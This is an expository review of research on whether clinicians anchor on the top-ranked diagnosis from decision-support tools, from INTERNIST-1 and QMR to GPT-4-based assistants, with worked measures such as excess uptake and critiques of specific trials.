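# Do clinicians anchor on the first diagnosis a decision-support tool suggests?

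## What do these tools show a clinician, and how can anchoring be measured?

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ordered by likelihood. A doctor who sees a patient with fever and a new heart murmur might put an infected heart valve first and leukaemia further down, then order tests to tell the two apart. Diagnostic decision-support tools are programs that take a patient's findings and return candidate diagnoses. They date from the 1960s and now range from hand-built medical expert systems to general-purpose large language models. Most list the most probable diagnosis first.

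Anchoring means staying closer to an early idea or suggestion than the evidence warrants. The diagnosis at the top of a tool's list is an obvious candidate for an anchor. A clinician might adopt it when it is wrong, drop a correct diagnosis she had already written down, or stop reading before she reaches the correct one further down the list. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The two overlap when a clinician follows a tool's first suggestion too readily, but they have different causes. A doctor can anchor on a colleague's early remark without using a machine, or defer to a computer alert that arrives at the end of her reasoning.

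Whether clinicians anchor on these lists depends partly on what they see on the screen, and partly on how much belief it deserves.

*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) gives an example from QMR, a program that Miller and his colleagues in Pittsburgh wrote for desktop computers in the 1980s. When the user enters fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR returns a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slow infection of the heart valves, is first, and acute lymphocytic leukaemia is also on the list.

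Newer tools often give shorter lists. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on 11 tools and found a mean of 48.5 diagnoses per list in a study of QMR, compared with 13 and 30 in two studies of the newer, web-based Isabel. Isabel can still return up to 100 ranked diagnoses, with red markers on the dangerous ones, according to the 2022 paper *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*. It also grades each diagnosis as "more likely", "likely" or "less likely". *Cracking the code* (2025) compared Isabel with hospital case conferences on rare diseases and found that, among the first ten diagnoses, a median of four were graded "more likely", five "likely" and none "less likely". A clinician looking at a typical Isabel list therefore sees several diagnoses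 graded "more likely", and only their order distinguishes the first from the others.

That order also depends on what the clinician typed. *GIDEON* (2005), an account of a web tool for infectious diseases, describes a sample patient with fever and joint pain after a trip to Indonesia. The tool ranks chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, first and Mycoplasma infection second. If the user had also entered that the patient had no cough, Mycoplasma infection would have become less likely and chikungunya more likely. A tool's list is therefore not a fully independent second opinion, because the clinician chooses which findings to enter.

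### How the programs order their lists

ILIAD, a program from the University of Utah that features in several of the 1990s trials, ranks diseases by Bayes' rule. It starts from how common each disease is and adjusts for how often patients with that disease have the findings in question:

P(disease | findings) is proportional to P(disease) × P(findings | disease)

In an invented example, disease A affects 10 in 1,000 patients of this kind and disease B affects 1 in 1,000. A first finding occurs in 20% of patients with A and 90% of patients with B. Multiplying each disease's rate by the frequency of the finding gives 0.002 for A and 0.0009 for B, so A ranks first even though the finding is much more common in patients with B. A second finding occurs in 30% of patients with A and 90% of patients with B. Multiplying by these frequencies gives 0.0006 for A and 0.00081 for B, so B now ranks first.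 (This assumes that the two findings occur independently within each disease.) St. Marie, Perkhounkova and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management for Headache*, point out that disease rates vary from place to place, so the ranking is only a crude guide, and that a disease has to fall to a very low probability before a clinician can rule it out. The method remains in use. MidasMed, the program described in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022), also sorts diagnoses by descending relative probability.

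QMR relies on expert judgement and literature review instead of measured probabilities. Its knowledge base has a profile of each disease that lists findings, each with two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Miller compares evoking strength to a positive predictive value and frequency to a test's sensitivity.

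QMR took this knowledge base from an earlier program, INTERNIST-1. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the arithmetic that program used to rank diseases from these numbers. Each finding that a disease explains adds points according to its evoking strength, from 1 point at strength 0 to 80 at strength 5. Each expected finding that the patient lacks subtracts 1 to 30 points, according to its frequency. Each finding that the disease leaves unexplained subtracts 2 to 40 points, according to a third number, its general importance. Diseases linked to an established diagnosis get a bonus. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for instance, recent vomiting has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Vomiting adds only 1 point, since so many illnesses cause it, but its absence subtracts 15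 points.

INTERNIST-1 then sorted the diseases by score and settled on the top one once it led its nearest competitor by 90 points. The absolute score did not matter, so the leading diagnosis could be a weak match that only beat weaker ones. Miller and colleagues also found that the program counted related findings twice. Raised bilirubin in the blood usually brings bilirubin in the urine with it, yet each scored separately, so the program favoured the most common explanation too strongly. A wide lead could therefore result from counting one abnormality twice.

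A large language model has no such table of diseases. It generates text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the case description, the request and the text already written, so the second diagnosis in a list depends partly on the first. When asked to rank ten diagnoses by likelihood, the model draws on patterns from its training and does not necessarily compute a probability for each disease and sort the results. A percentage beside a diagnosis may also be generated text rather than a calculated probability. Repeating the same request can produce a different order. Many recent models work through a case at length before writing the list, which may improve the order but does not give the clinician a calculation to check line by line.

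### How often the first entry has been right

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it is among the first k. Most evaluations of the older tools were looser still and counted a success if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list. By that measure, Riches and colleagues found a pooled rate of 70%, with individual results from 25% to 98%, the highest based on only five cases. Results varied so widely that the average doesn't describe any particular tool. The reviewers also noted that manufacturers had funded some of the studies.

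First-place rates were much lower. Riches and colleagues found two studies that reported them, with rates of 28% for a program named RECONSIDER in 1985 and 23% for QMR in 1999. The correct diagnosis was in the top ten in 78% of cases for Isabel in 2007 and 68% for RECONSIDER in 1985. In a 2003 study of QMR and ILIAD, the top-ten rate was 51% for one program and 44% for the other. Both RECONSIDER figures come from the same study of 797 patients, so subtracting one from the other shows that the correct diagnosis ranked second to tenth in 40% of cases, more often than it ranked first.

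INTERNIST-1 did better on a smaller test that favored the program. Miller and colleagues included only cases whose diagnoses were all in its knowledge base, which excluded more than half of those they looked at. They ran it on 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses in total. It either settled on the correct diagnosis or put it at the top of an unresolved list 25 times, compared with 28 correct diagnoses for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the expert discussants.

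The best-known comparison of the period is Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 challenging cases from real patients, and the researchers entered them into DXplain, ILIAD, Meditel and QMR. The programs' proportions of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, which covers the same programs and cases, counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, so these proportions do not show how often it ranked first. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant. Yet each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but, on reflection, considered relevant. A clinician who looked only at the top of the list would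 have had little protection from the irrelevant diagnoses and might have missed the relevant ones the experts had not thought of.

Accuracy also depends on the cases. In the 2022 evaluation, Isabel's list contained the expert diagnosis in 68% of 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but in 29.7% of 74 cases from Afghanistan. A doctor who learned how far to trust the tool from the journal cases would have relied on it too much in the Afghan ones.

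None of these percentages can be applied to a current language model, and even a recent source can give a misleading figure. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic vignettes (written or simulated patient cases), while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. The 92% measures open-ended diagnostic reasoning, not how often the model's first diagnosis was correct, and newer models have since superseded GPT-4. The trial does show that clinicians can have access to a high-scoring tool and gain almost nothing from it.

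### Four outcomes, two errors and one subtraction

The simplest way to study a tool's influence is to ask clinicians for a differential diagnosis, let them consult the tool, and ask again. If the experimenter knows the correct diagnosis, every case falls into one of four groups.

| Correct diagnosis on the clinician's list before | On the list after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept |
| No | Yes | Gained (a positive consultation) |
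| Yes | No | Lost (a negative consultation) |
| No | No | Never listed |

Comparing average accuracy before and after hides the two middle rows, because gains and losses cancel. If 15 clinicians in 100 gain the correct diagnosis and 5 lose it, the average rises by 10 points and doesn't show the 5 losses. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) is the best-known trial of this design, and it used ILIAD and QMR. The loss rate also depends on the denominator, because only clinicians who began with the correct diagnosis can lose it. Five losses among 100 clinicians is a rate of 5%, but if only 50 of them began with the correct diagnosis, the rate among those 50 is 10%. The four groups also ignore rank, so a clinician who moves the correct diagnosis from first to fifth on her list still counts as having kept it.

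Two kinds of error directly involve the tool's list. A commission error is accepting a wrong suggestion, and an omission error is failing to take up a correct diagnosis that the tool displayed. Missing the correct diagnosis is not an omission error if the tool didn't display it. Riches and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians passed over a correct diagnosis that the tool had displayed. One is a pilot by Elstein, Friedman and colleagues (1996), *Effects of a decision support system on the diagnostic accuracy of users*.

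Counting agreement with the tool tells a researcher surprisingly little about its influence, since clinicians and programs often reach the same diagnosis separately. Excess uptake corrects for this:

excess uptake = P(clinician lists the tool's diagnosis | tool's list shown) − P(clinician lists the same diagnosis | tool's list not shown)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 comparable doctors read a vignette about sudden breathlessness. A random 100 of them also see a tool's list of diagnoses, which puts a clot in the lung first, and 70 of these doctors write down a clot. Raw agreement is 70%, but this overstates the tool's effect, because 55 of the 100 doctors who saw no list also write down a clot from the case alone. Excess uptake is 70% − 55%, or 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be close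 to zero.

In a second invented vignette, the tool suggests a rare metabolic disease. Of the doctors who see the suggestion, 25% list the disease, compared with 5% of those who do not see it. Agreement is far lower than in the first vignette, but excess uptake is higher, at 20 percentage points. A study that reported only agreement would therefore wrongly rank the first suggestion as more influential.

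The measure gives only the net effect, so if the suggestion persuades 20 doctors to list the disease and puts off 5 who would otherwise have listed it, the result is 15. It also needs a separate comparison group. If the baseline is the same doctors' earlier answers, the result mixes the tool's influence with changes they made because they reread the case. The measure also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad.

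### When following the first suggestion is reasonable

Sánchez distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms her own hypotheses first, treats the tool's output as one more piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors her judgement and she resolves disagreement by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two types of doctor. Experimenters have difficulty telling them apart because both can produce the same written answer.

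In another invented case, a tool's first suggestion is right in 60 of 100 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 45. Both are right in 35, only the tool in 25, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 30. If she cannot tell the tool's good suggestions from its bad ones, her best policy is to follow it every time. She then gets 60 cases right instead of the 45 she would get working alone, but she also accepts 40 wrong suggestions and abandons 10 correct diagnoses of her own. A hospital should worry about these errors, but they do not show that she gave the tool more weight than its accuracy justified.

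Evidence of anchoring therefore has to show that clinicians rely on the tool more than its accuracy and the facts of the case justify. Researchers can test this with wrong suggestions, provided that the vignette contains findings that count against them. Clinicians who weigh those findings should accept wrong suggestions much less often than correct ones. If excess uptake is about the same for both, clinicians are putting the suggestion ahead of the findings. Researchers can also vary what they tell clinicians about the tool. Clinicians who follow it just as often when they know it is right 30% of the time as when they know it is right 80% of the time are not adjusting to its reliability.

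When a clinician gives up a correct diagnosis after using the tool, this is stronger evidence of anchoring if they switched to the tool's first suggestion, and if fewer clinicians give up correct diagnoses after rereading the case without the tool. The evidence is stronger still if the findings favoured the original diagnosis, because the clinician then had both the right answer and grounds for keeping it.

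Neglect of the lower entries is harder to interpret because higher-ranked diagnoses are normally more likely to be correct. In the RECONSIDER study, the first entry was correct in 28% of cases and one of entries two to ten in another 40%, an average of between 4% and 5% each. The first entry therefore deserved about six times as much attention as a typical lower one, but a clinician who stopped there would still have missed the correct diagnosis more often than found it. An experiment can distinguish sensible use of rank from anchoring by showing all participants the same ten diagnoses, with the correct one first for half of them and sixth for the rest, and telling everyone that the order is random. Any difference in how often the two groups choose the correct diagnosis then comes from its position alone.

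## How often do clinicians adopt what the tool lists first?

The simplest evidence comes from *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2012), a study of 20 residents in their first year of hospital training at Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents read summaries of three real cases: an ovarian cancer, a colon cancer and an appendicitis. For each case, they named the most likely diagnosis and up to two others, with a test or referral for each. They then saw the list of diagnoses from DXplain, the hospital's own decision-support tool, and answered again. DXplain listed 15 to 20 diseases per case, with plus signs beside the better-supported ones, and always put the correct diagnosis first.

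After seeing DXplain's list, between 30% and 35% of the residents, depending on the case, moved the correct diagnosis to the top of their own list. In the colon cancer and appendicitis cases, 7 of 20 did so, but some residents had already put the correct diagnosis first, so the rate among those who could move it was higher than 35%. The ovarian cancer case avoids this problem because nobody had ovarian cancer first before seeing DXplain's list, and 6 of 20 had it first afterwards.

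Only 3 of the 20 residents listed ovarian cancer at first, since the patient's urinary frequency and bloating suggested a bladder or bowel problem. Another 13 added it after seeing DXplain's list, which had it at the top. Of the 16 who then listed it, 6 ranked it first and 10 ranked it second or third. The other 4 residents left it out. The adoption rate in this case is therefore 76% if adopting means listing the diagnosis (13 of the 17 who had not already listed it), or 30% if it means ranking the diagnosis first (6 of 20). Listing it may be enough for a dangerous disease that a scan can find. After seeing the list, 13 residents added an appropriate test or referral that they had left out the first time.

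Feldman and colleagues had no control group of residents who answered twice without seeing the list, so some of the changes could have come from a second look at the case. Seventeen of the 20 residents missed the diagnosis in the ovarian cancer case on first reading. Residents took only 2.3 minutes on average between their first and second answers, and it is unlikely that 13 of the 17 would have thought of ovarian cancer unaided in that time. In the other two cases only 4 and 5 residents added the correct diagnosis, and rereading could explain more of the change.

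Even with a control group, the study could not have separated the effect of the list from the effect of its order. Every resident saw the correct diagnosis, ovarian cancer, listed first, so we can't know how many would have chosen it if it had been listed tenth.

A bigger problem is that the tool's first suggestion was correct in all three cases, so it could not lead anyone to a wrong diagnosis. A resident who copied it without thinking would have given the same answers as one who checked it against the findings and agreed with it. Feldman and colleagues disclose that they deliberately chose serious diagnoses that DXplain had found, and that they worked for the laboratory that developed DXplain and earned royalties from it. Their figures measure how often inexperienced doctors promote a correct suggestion in a hard case, so they are poor evidence for or against anchoring.

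*Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, a 2026 survey of Italian physicians, has the same weakness. The physicians rated their agreement with three diagnoses from ChatGPT, the first of which was correct. Mean agreement was 4.07 for the first diagnosis, 1.82 for the second and 2.57 for the third. The physicians clearly weren't following the order all the way down, but their preference for the first diagnosis could reflect its position, its correctness or both.

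Residents in the DXplain study may also have adopted fewer of the tool's suggestions because they had to commit to their own diagnoses before seeing its list. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, which used a similar two-stage design with a newer tool, reports that clinicians tended to stay with their own initial list and that the design may have strengthened this tendency.

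### A control group and some wrong lists

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, ran a trial that had both a control group and wrong lists. In January 2021 they randomly assigned 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to read 16 vignettes with or without a list of diagnoses from an AI system. The system interviews patients before they see a doctor and writes up their histories. Both groups read the histories it had written, and only one group also saw its ten leading diagnoses. The physicians had two minutes per vignette to write up to three diagnoses of their own, with the most likely first. (The paper's abstract can be read as saying that the AI offered up to three diagnoses. Three was the limit for the physicians.)

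The researchers chose the vignettes so that the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16. That proportion is close to what *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports for an AI symptom checker at the hospital that supplied the cases, which included the final diagnosis among its first ten suggestions for 45.1% of 381 patients. In the trial, the correct diagnosis was first on the AI's list in only four vignettes, and fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth in the other four that included it. A physician who always adopted the first suggestion as her leading diagnosis would therefore have been right a quarter of the time.

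Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the list. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in 57.4% of their answers with the list and 56.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 12 better, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm.

The average also combines two differences in opposite directions. When the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw the list gave that diagnosis in 84.1% of answers, compared with 72.7% for those who did not see it. When the list missed the correct diagnosis, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are in the direction expected if physicians were taking diagnoses from the list whether or not they were correct.

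Harada and colleagues also counted omission errors, in which physicians who saw the list missed a correct diagnosis that was on it. This happened in 14 of the 88 answers where the list included the correct diagnosis (15.9%). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses in about 27% of their answers, so access to the list seems to have reduced misses.

Commission errors occurred in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%). An answer counted only if every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list, so an answer with two wrong AI diagnoses and one wrong idea of the physician's own did not count. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the control group, but those physicians must sometimes have written only wrong diagnoses that happened to be on the list they never saw. The list therefore probably caused fewer than 26 of these errors, though how many fewer is unknown.

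### How much of the physicians' lists came from the AI

In a second paper on the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) checked whether each of the 975 diagnoses the physicians wrote matched any of the ten on the AI's list. The control group never saw the list, so the difference between the groups' match rates is the excess uptake, measured here as a share of diagnoses instead of a share of clinicians.

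| Physicians' diagnoses | Matched the AI, with list | Matched the AI, without list | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 344 of 490 (70.2%) | 267 of 485 (55.1%) | 15.2 |
| AI's list contained the correct diagnosis | 207 of 246 (84.1%) | 168 of 237 (70.9%) | 13.3 |
| AI's list missed the correct diagnosis | 137 of 244 (56.1%) | 99 of 248 (39.9%) | 16.2 |
| Physician's first diagnosis | 141 of 176 (80.1%) | 123 of 176 (69.9%) | 10.2 |
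| Physician's second diagnosis | 116 of 173 (67.1%) | 85 of 172 (49.4%) | 17.6 |
| Physician's third diagnosis | 87 of 141 (61.7%) | 59 of 137 (43.1%) | 18.6 |

In the last three rows, the ranks are positions on the physician's list, not the AI's, and a match with the AI's tenth diagnosis counts as much as a match with its first. The 80.1% is therefore the share of physicians' leading diagnoses that appeared anywhere among the AI's ten. This analysis did not measure how many physicians adopted the AI's first suggestion. One of the paper's peer reviewers mistook some of the counts for numbers of physicians. In the published exchange, Harada and colleagues explain that they are numbers of diagnoses and add captions to the tables to make this clear.

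The list appears to have affected the physicians' first diagnosis about as much as their second and third, once the room for change is taken into account. The excess in matches is largest in the second and third places, but more diagnoses there could have changed. Without the list, 30% of first diagnoses did not match the AI, compared with 57% of third diagnoses. Dividing the excess by the share that did not match without the list gives about a third in all three positions.

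The rows for correct and incorrect lists bear more directly on anchoring. Physicians who saw the AI's lists matched them 28 points less often when the lists missed the correct diagnosis. Most of this gap must come from the cases themselves, because the gap was 31 points in the control group, which never saw the lists. This undermines Harada and colleagues' conclusion that physicians could tell good lists from bad ones to some degree.

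Excess uptake, which removes this baseline, was about the same for lists that contained the correct diagnosis (13 points) as for lists that missed it (16 points). This would be expected if physicians paid little attention to the quality of the list, but it isn't conclusive, because the room for change again differs. As a share of the diagnoses that would not have matched anyway, the excess was about 46% for lists with the correct diagnosis and 27% for lists without it, which suggests that physicians did distinguish somewhat between the lists. In a sample this small, that difference could be chance. Even a list that contained the correct diagnosis also had nine wrong ones, so this compares better lists with worse ones rather than right suggestions with wrong ones.

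The counts help explain why the physicians took so much from the list but gained so little accuracy. The group with the list wrote 77 more diagnoses that matched the AI than the control group did, but only about ten of these were additional correct answers. Some wrong diagnoses are unavoidable, since a differential diagnosis is supposed to include conditions that the patient turns out not to have. But the physicians could write only three diagnoses per case, and the two groups wrote nearly the same number in total, so diagnoses from the AI took the place of others. In the vignettes where the AI's list missed the correct diagnosis, only a diagnosis from outside the list could be correct. Physicians who saw the list wrote 107 of these, compared with 149 in the control group.

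The researchers did not plan this analysis before the trial, and they treated the 975 diagnoses as independent although only 22 people made them. One physician with unusual habits could contribute 48 diagnoses, so the published confidence interval for the overall excess, 8.9 to 21.4 points, is probably too narrow. The excess also varied with experience and with trust in the AI, so a different mix of physicians could have produced a different average.

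### The same assistant, visible and hidden

A later experiment came closer to measuring how often doctors adopt the leading suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family doctors in Madrid to hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on the language model GPT-4o followed each conversation and produced a list of possible diagnoses, which it updated as the doctor asked questions. The doctor could see the list in 140 consultations, chosen at random, but not in the other 120.

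The researchers then compared the doctor's first diagnosis with the suggestions that the assistant had rated highly likely. More than one suggestion could be rated that way, so a match was not always with the top of the list, but this measure is much narrower than a match with any of ten. The two matched in 102 of 140 consultations with the list visible (73%) and 66 of 120 with it hidden (55%). The excess uptake was about 18 percentage points, close to the figure from the Japanese trial, although the tool, country and method were different.

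The excess also varied little with the quality of the suggestion. When the assistant was right, 82% of doctors' first diagnoses matched a visible suggestion and 64% matched a hidden one, an excess of about 18 points. When it was wrong, the figures were 57% and 40%, an excess of about 16 points. As in the Japanese trial, doctors look more discerning if we divide the excess by the share of diagnoses that would not have matched anyway, which gives about half for correct suggestions and just over a quarter for wrong ones. These are raw percentages, and the excess for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant in the researchers' own model, which allowed for differences between doctors and between cases.

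The hidden list is a good but imperfect baseline, because the visible assistant also suggested questions for the doctor to ask. Asking them changed the conversation from which the assistant drew its diagnoses, and this could have brought the doctor's and the assistant's diagnoses closer together even if the doctor never read the list. The study also has a commercial connection, since the authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

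Accuracy did improve in Madrid. After adjustment, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the visible assistant and 62.3% without it. The tool's own accuracy is a likely reason for the difference from the Japanese trial. The assistant's leading suggestion was right in roughly 60% of consultations, whereas the Japanese system listed the correct diagnosis first in 25% of vignettes and missed it altogether in half. Physicians seem to have followed the two tools to a similar extent, and only one of the tools was good enough to reward them for it. (The doctors in Madrid also had no access to reference works in either condition, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a real surgery.)

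### Real consultations

Experiments with vignettes and simulated patients do not show what doctors do with real patients. The largest count comes from 102,059 online primary care visits in the United States between October 2022 and January 2023, which Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023) describe in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*. An AI system interviewed each patient and passed its summary and candidate diagnoses to a clinician, who made the final decision. The tool came from the company K Health and offered up to five diagnoses, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Achieves High Diagnostic Accuracy in Virtual Primary Care Setting*.

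Clinicians chose the top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and one of the listed diagnoses in 84.2%, so nearly three in four of the diagnoses they chose from the list were ranked first. But they might have reached many of the same diagnoses without the tool. The Madrid doctors matched the assistant's leading suggestions 55% of the time when they could not see them, and patients who book an online visit probably have more straightforward complaints than those simulated patients did. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, notes that the percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians saw the AI's diagnoses before choosing their own. The percentages also can't measure adoption without comparison visits in which clinicians did not see the list.

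A doctor's diagnosis can match the tool's suggestion even if the doctor never saw it. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied an online urgent care clinic whose physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have viewed them.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, did have a randomized control group and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested PreA, a chatbot built on one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-4 models, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. Patients in two of the three groups talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes before their appointment, alone or with help from staff. The specialist then read PreA's report, which included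 a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. For control patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

PreA gave one to three possible diagnoses, each with the evidence for and against it. Its designers chose this format partly to reduce anchoring. Tao and colleagues do not describe the diagnoses as ranked by likelihood, so the trial tests whether doctors adopt an AI's suggestions in general and can't show whether they are more likely to adopt the first one.

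The evidence against adoption comes from 876 of the specialists' consultation notes. Tao and colleagues trained a program to identify which notes were for patients who had used PreA. Its F1 score was 0.57. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of PreA notes the program found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. About two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients, so labelling them by coin toss would also score about 0.57. Tao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting PreA's content.

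It is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the wording of PreA's report. The researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, where the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. But a doctor can adopt a diagnosis without such a program being able to detect it. If PreA's report leads one doctor to write gastritis instead of acid reflux, and another to write acid reflux instead of gastritis, both have changed their diagnosis to match PreA's, yet the two notes together contain the same diagnoses as before. The researchers also compared diagnoses between the groups directly, but only by counting how many each note contained, and that number would not change if a doctor replaced her own diagnosis with PreA's.

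Other results from the trial are more compatible with PreA having influenced specialists. PreA's report and the specialist's note agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of the cases compared. In most of the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare, at no more than 5.7%. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA as useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. If these specialists found the diagnoses so valuable, the diagnoses probably affected at least some of their decisions.

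Like the figure for the online visits, the 66.7% has no baseline. The control patients never talked to PreA, so there were no reports to compare with their doctors' notes. The trial could have measured excess uptake in more than 2,000 real consultations if the control patients had talked to PreA and the researchers had withheld their reports from the specialists, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their hidden list.

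## What happens when the first suggestion is wrong?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that when radiologists saw a ranked list whose first entry was wrong, their own diagnosis usually matched that entry. It did so in 63.3% of readings when the explanation beside the entry was correct, and in 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong. For radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis, the figures were only 25.0% and 30.6%. But the two groups were not shown the same mistakes, so the results do not reliably show that clinicians anchor on the first entry, or that a list of alternatives, which ought to broaden a clinician's thinking, makes anchoring worse.

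The experiment ran online in late November 2025 with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists had to write the diagnosis themselves instead of choosing from a list, and only a fully correct answer counted. For a patient with manganese poisoning, for example, "metabolic toxicity" did not count.

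The researchers generated the advice by giving GPT-4 the text and scans with three different prompts, and they did not correct its mistakes. They randomly assigned 24 radiologists to receive a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 to receive a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 to receive a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The other 24 received no advice.

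| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the leading diagnosis was correct | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Matched a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Matched a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Matched a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
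| Matched a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Accuracy compared with no advice | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

For the list, a match means agreement with the first of the five diagnoses. Only the step-by-step group clearly did better than the radiologists without advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The intervals for the other two groups include zero. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that lists may encourage automation bias and that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes.

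### Different formats, different mistakes

GPT-4 diagnosed each case separately for each format, and its mistakes sometimes differed between formats. The paper prints its three answers for a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind the eyelids, and tumours in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The single diagnosis and the step-by-step reasoning both pointed to melanoma, but the list began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. Only the radiologists who saw the list could therefore make a commission error on this patient by accepting a wrong suggestion.

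Some radiologists would probably have written "metastatic cancer" for her without any advice. To work out how much more often radiologists wrote the list's wrong diagnoses after seeing them, we need to know how often the control group wrote the same ones. The published match rates cover only the groups that received advice. The control group diagnosed the same cases in free text, so Spitzer and colleagues could calculate its rate, as could anyone else using the de-identified data they have made public.

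The missing baseline could account for the whole gap between the formats. The list's first entry was wrong in seven cases, which gives 210 readings, and between 66% and 78% of them matched it, depending on how many of the seven had a correct explanation. For the single diagnosis, the overall rate was about 28%. Suppose half of the radiologists would have made the list's mistakes unaided, but only a tenth would have made the single format's mistakes. Matching would then exceed the baseline by 16 to 28 points for the list and by about 18 points for the single diagnosis. These baselines are invented, but a baseline of a half is plausible. In the Madrid trial of simulated consultations, doctors matched the assistant's wrong suggestions 40% of the time when they could not see them.

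This kind of accident is more likely because only seven lists had a wrong first entry. Thirty radiologists saw each list, but one or two tempting wrong entries would still move the average a long way. The 63.3% is exactly what 19 out of 30 radiologists would produce on a single case.

In three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. It was first in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three, and missing from the list in the other four. The three cases are the most useful for judging whether radiologists anchored on the first entry, because the correct diagnosis was directly below the wrong one. In the other four, radiologists would have had to think of it themselves. But the published rates combine all seven cases, so the match rate in the three could be anywhere from about a quarter to 100%.

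### What happens when the cases are equal

In one comparison, Spitzer and colleagues removed the differences between the formats' mistakes by keeping only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. The list's disadvantage disappeared on these cases. Radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the step-by-step group, 89.6% for the single-diagnosis group and 77.6% for the control group.

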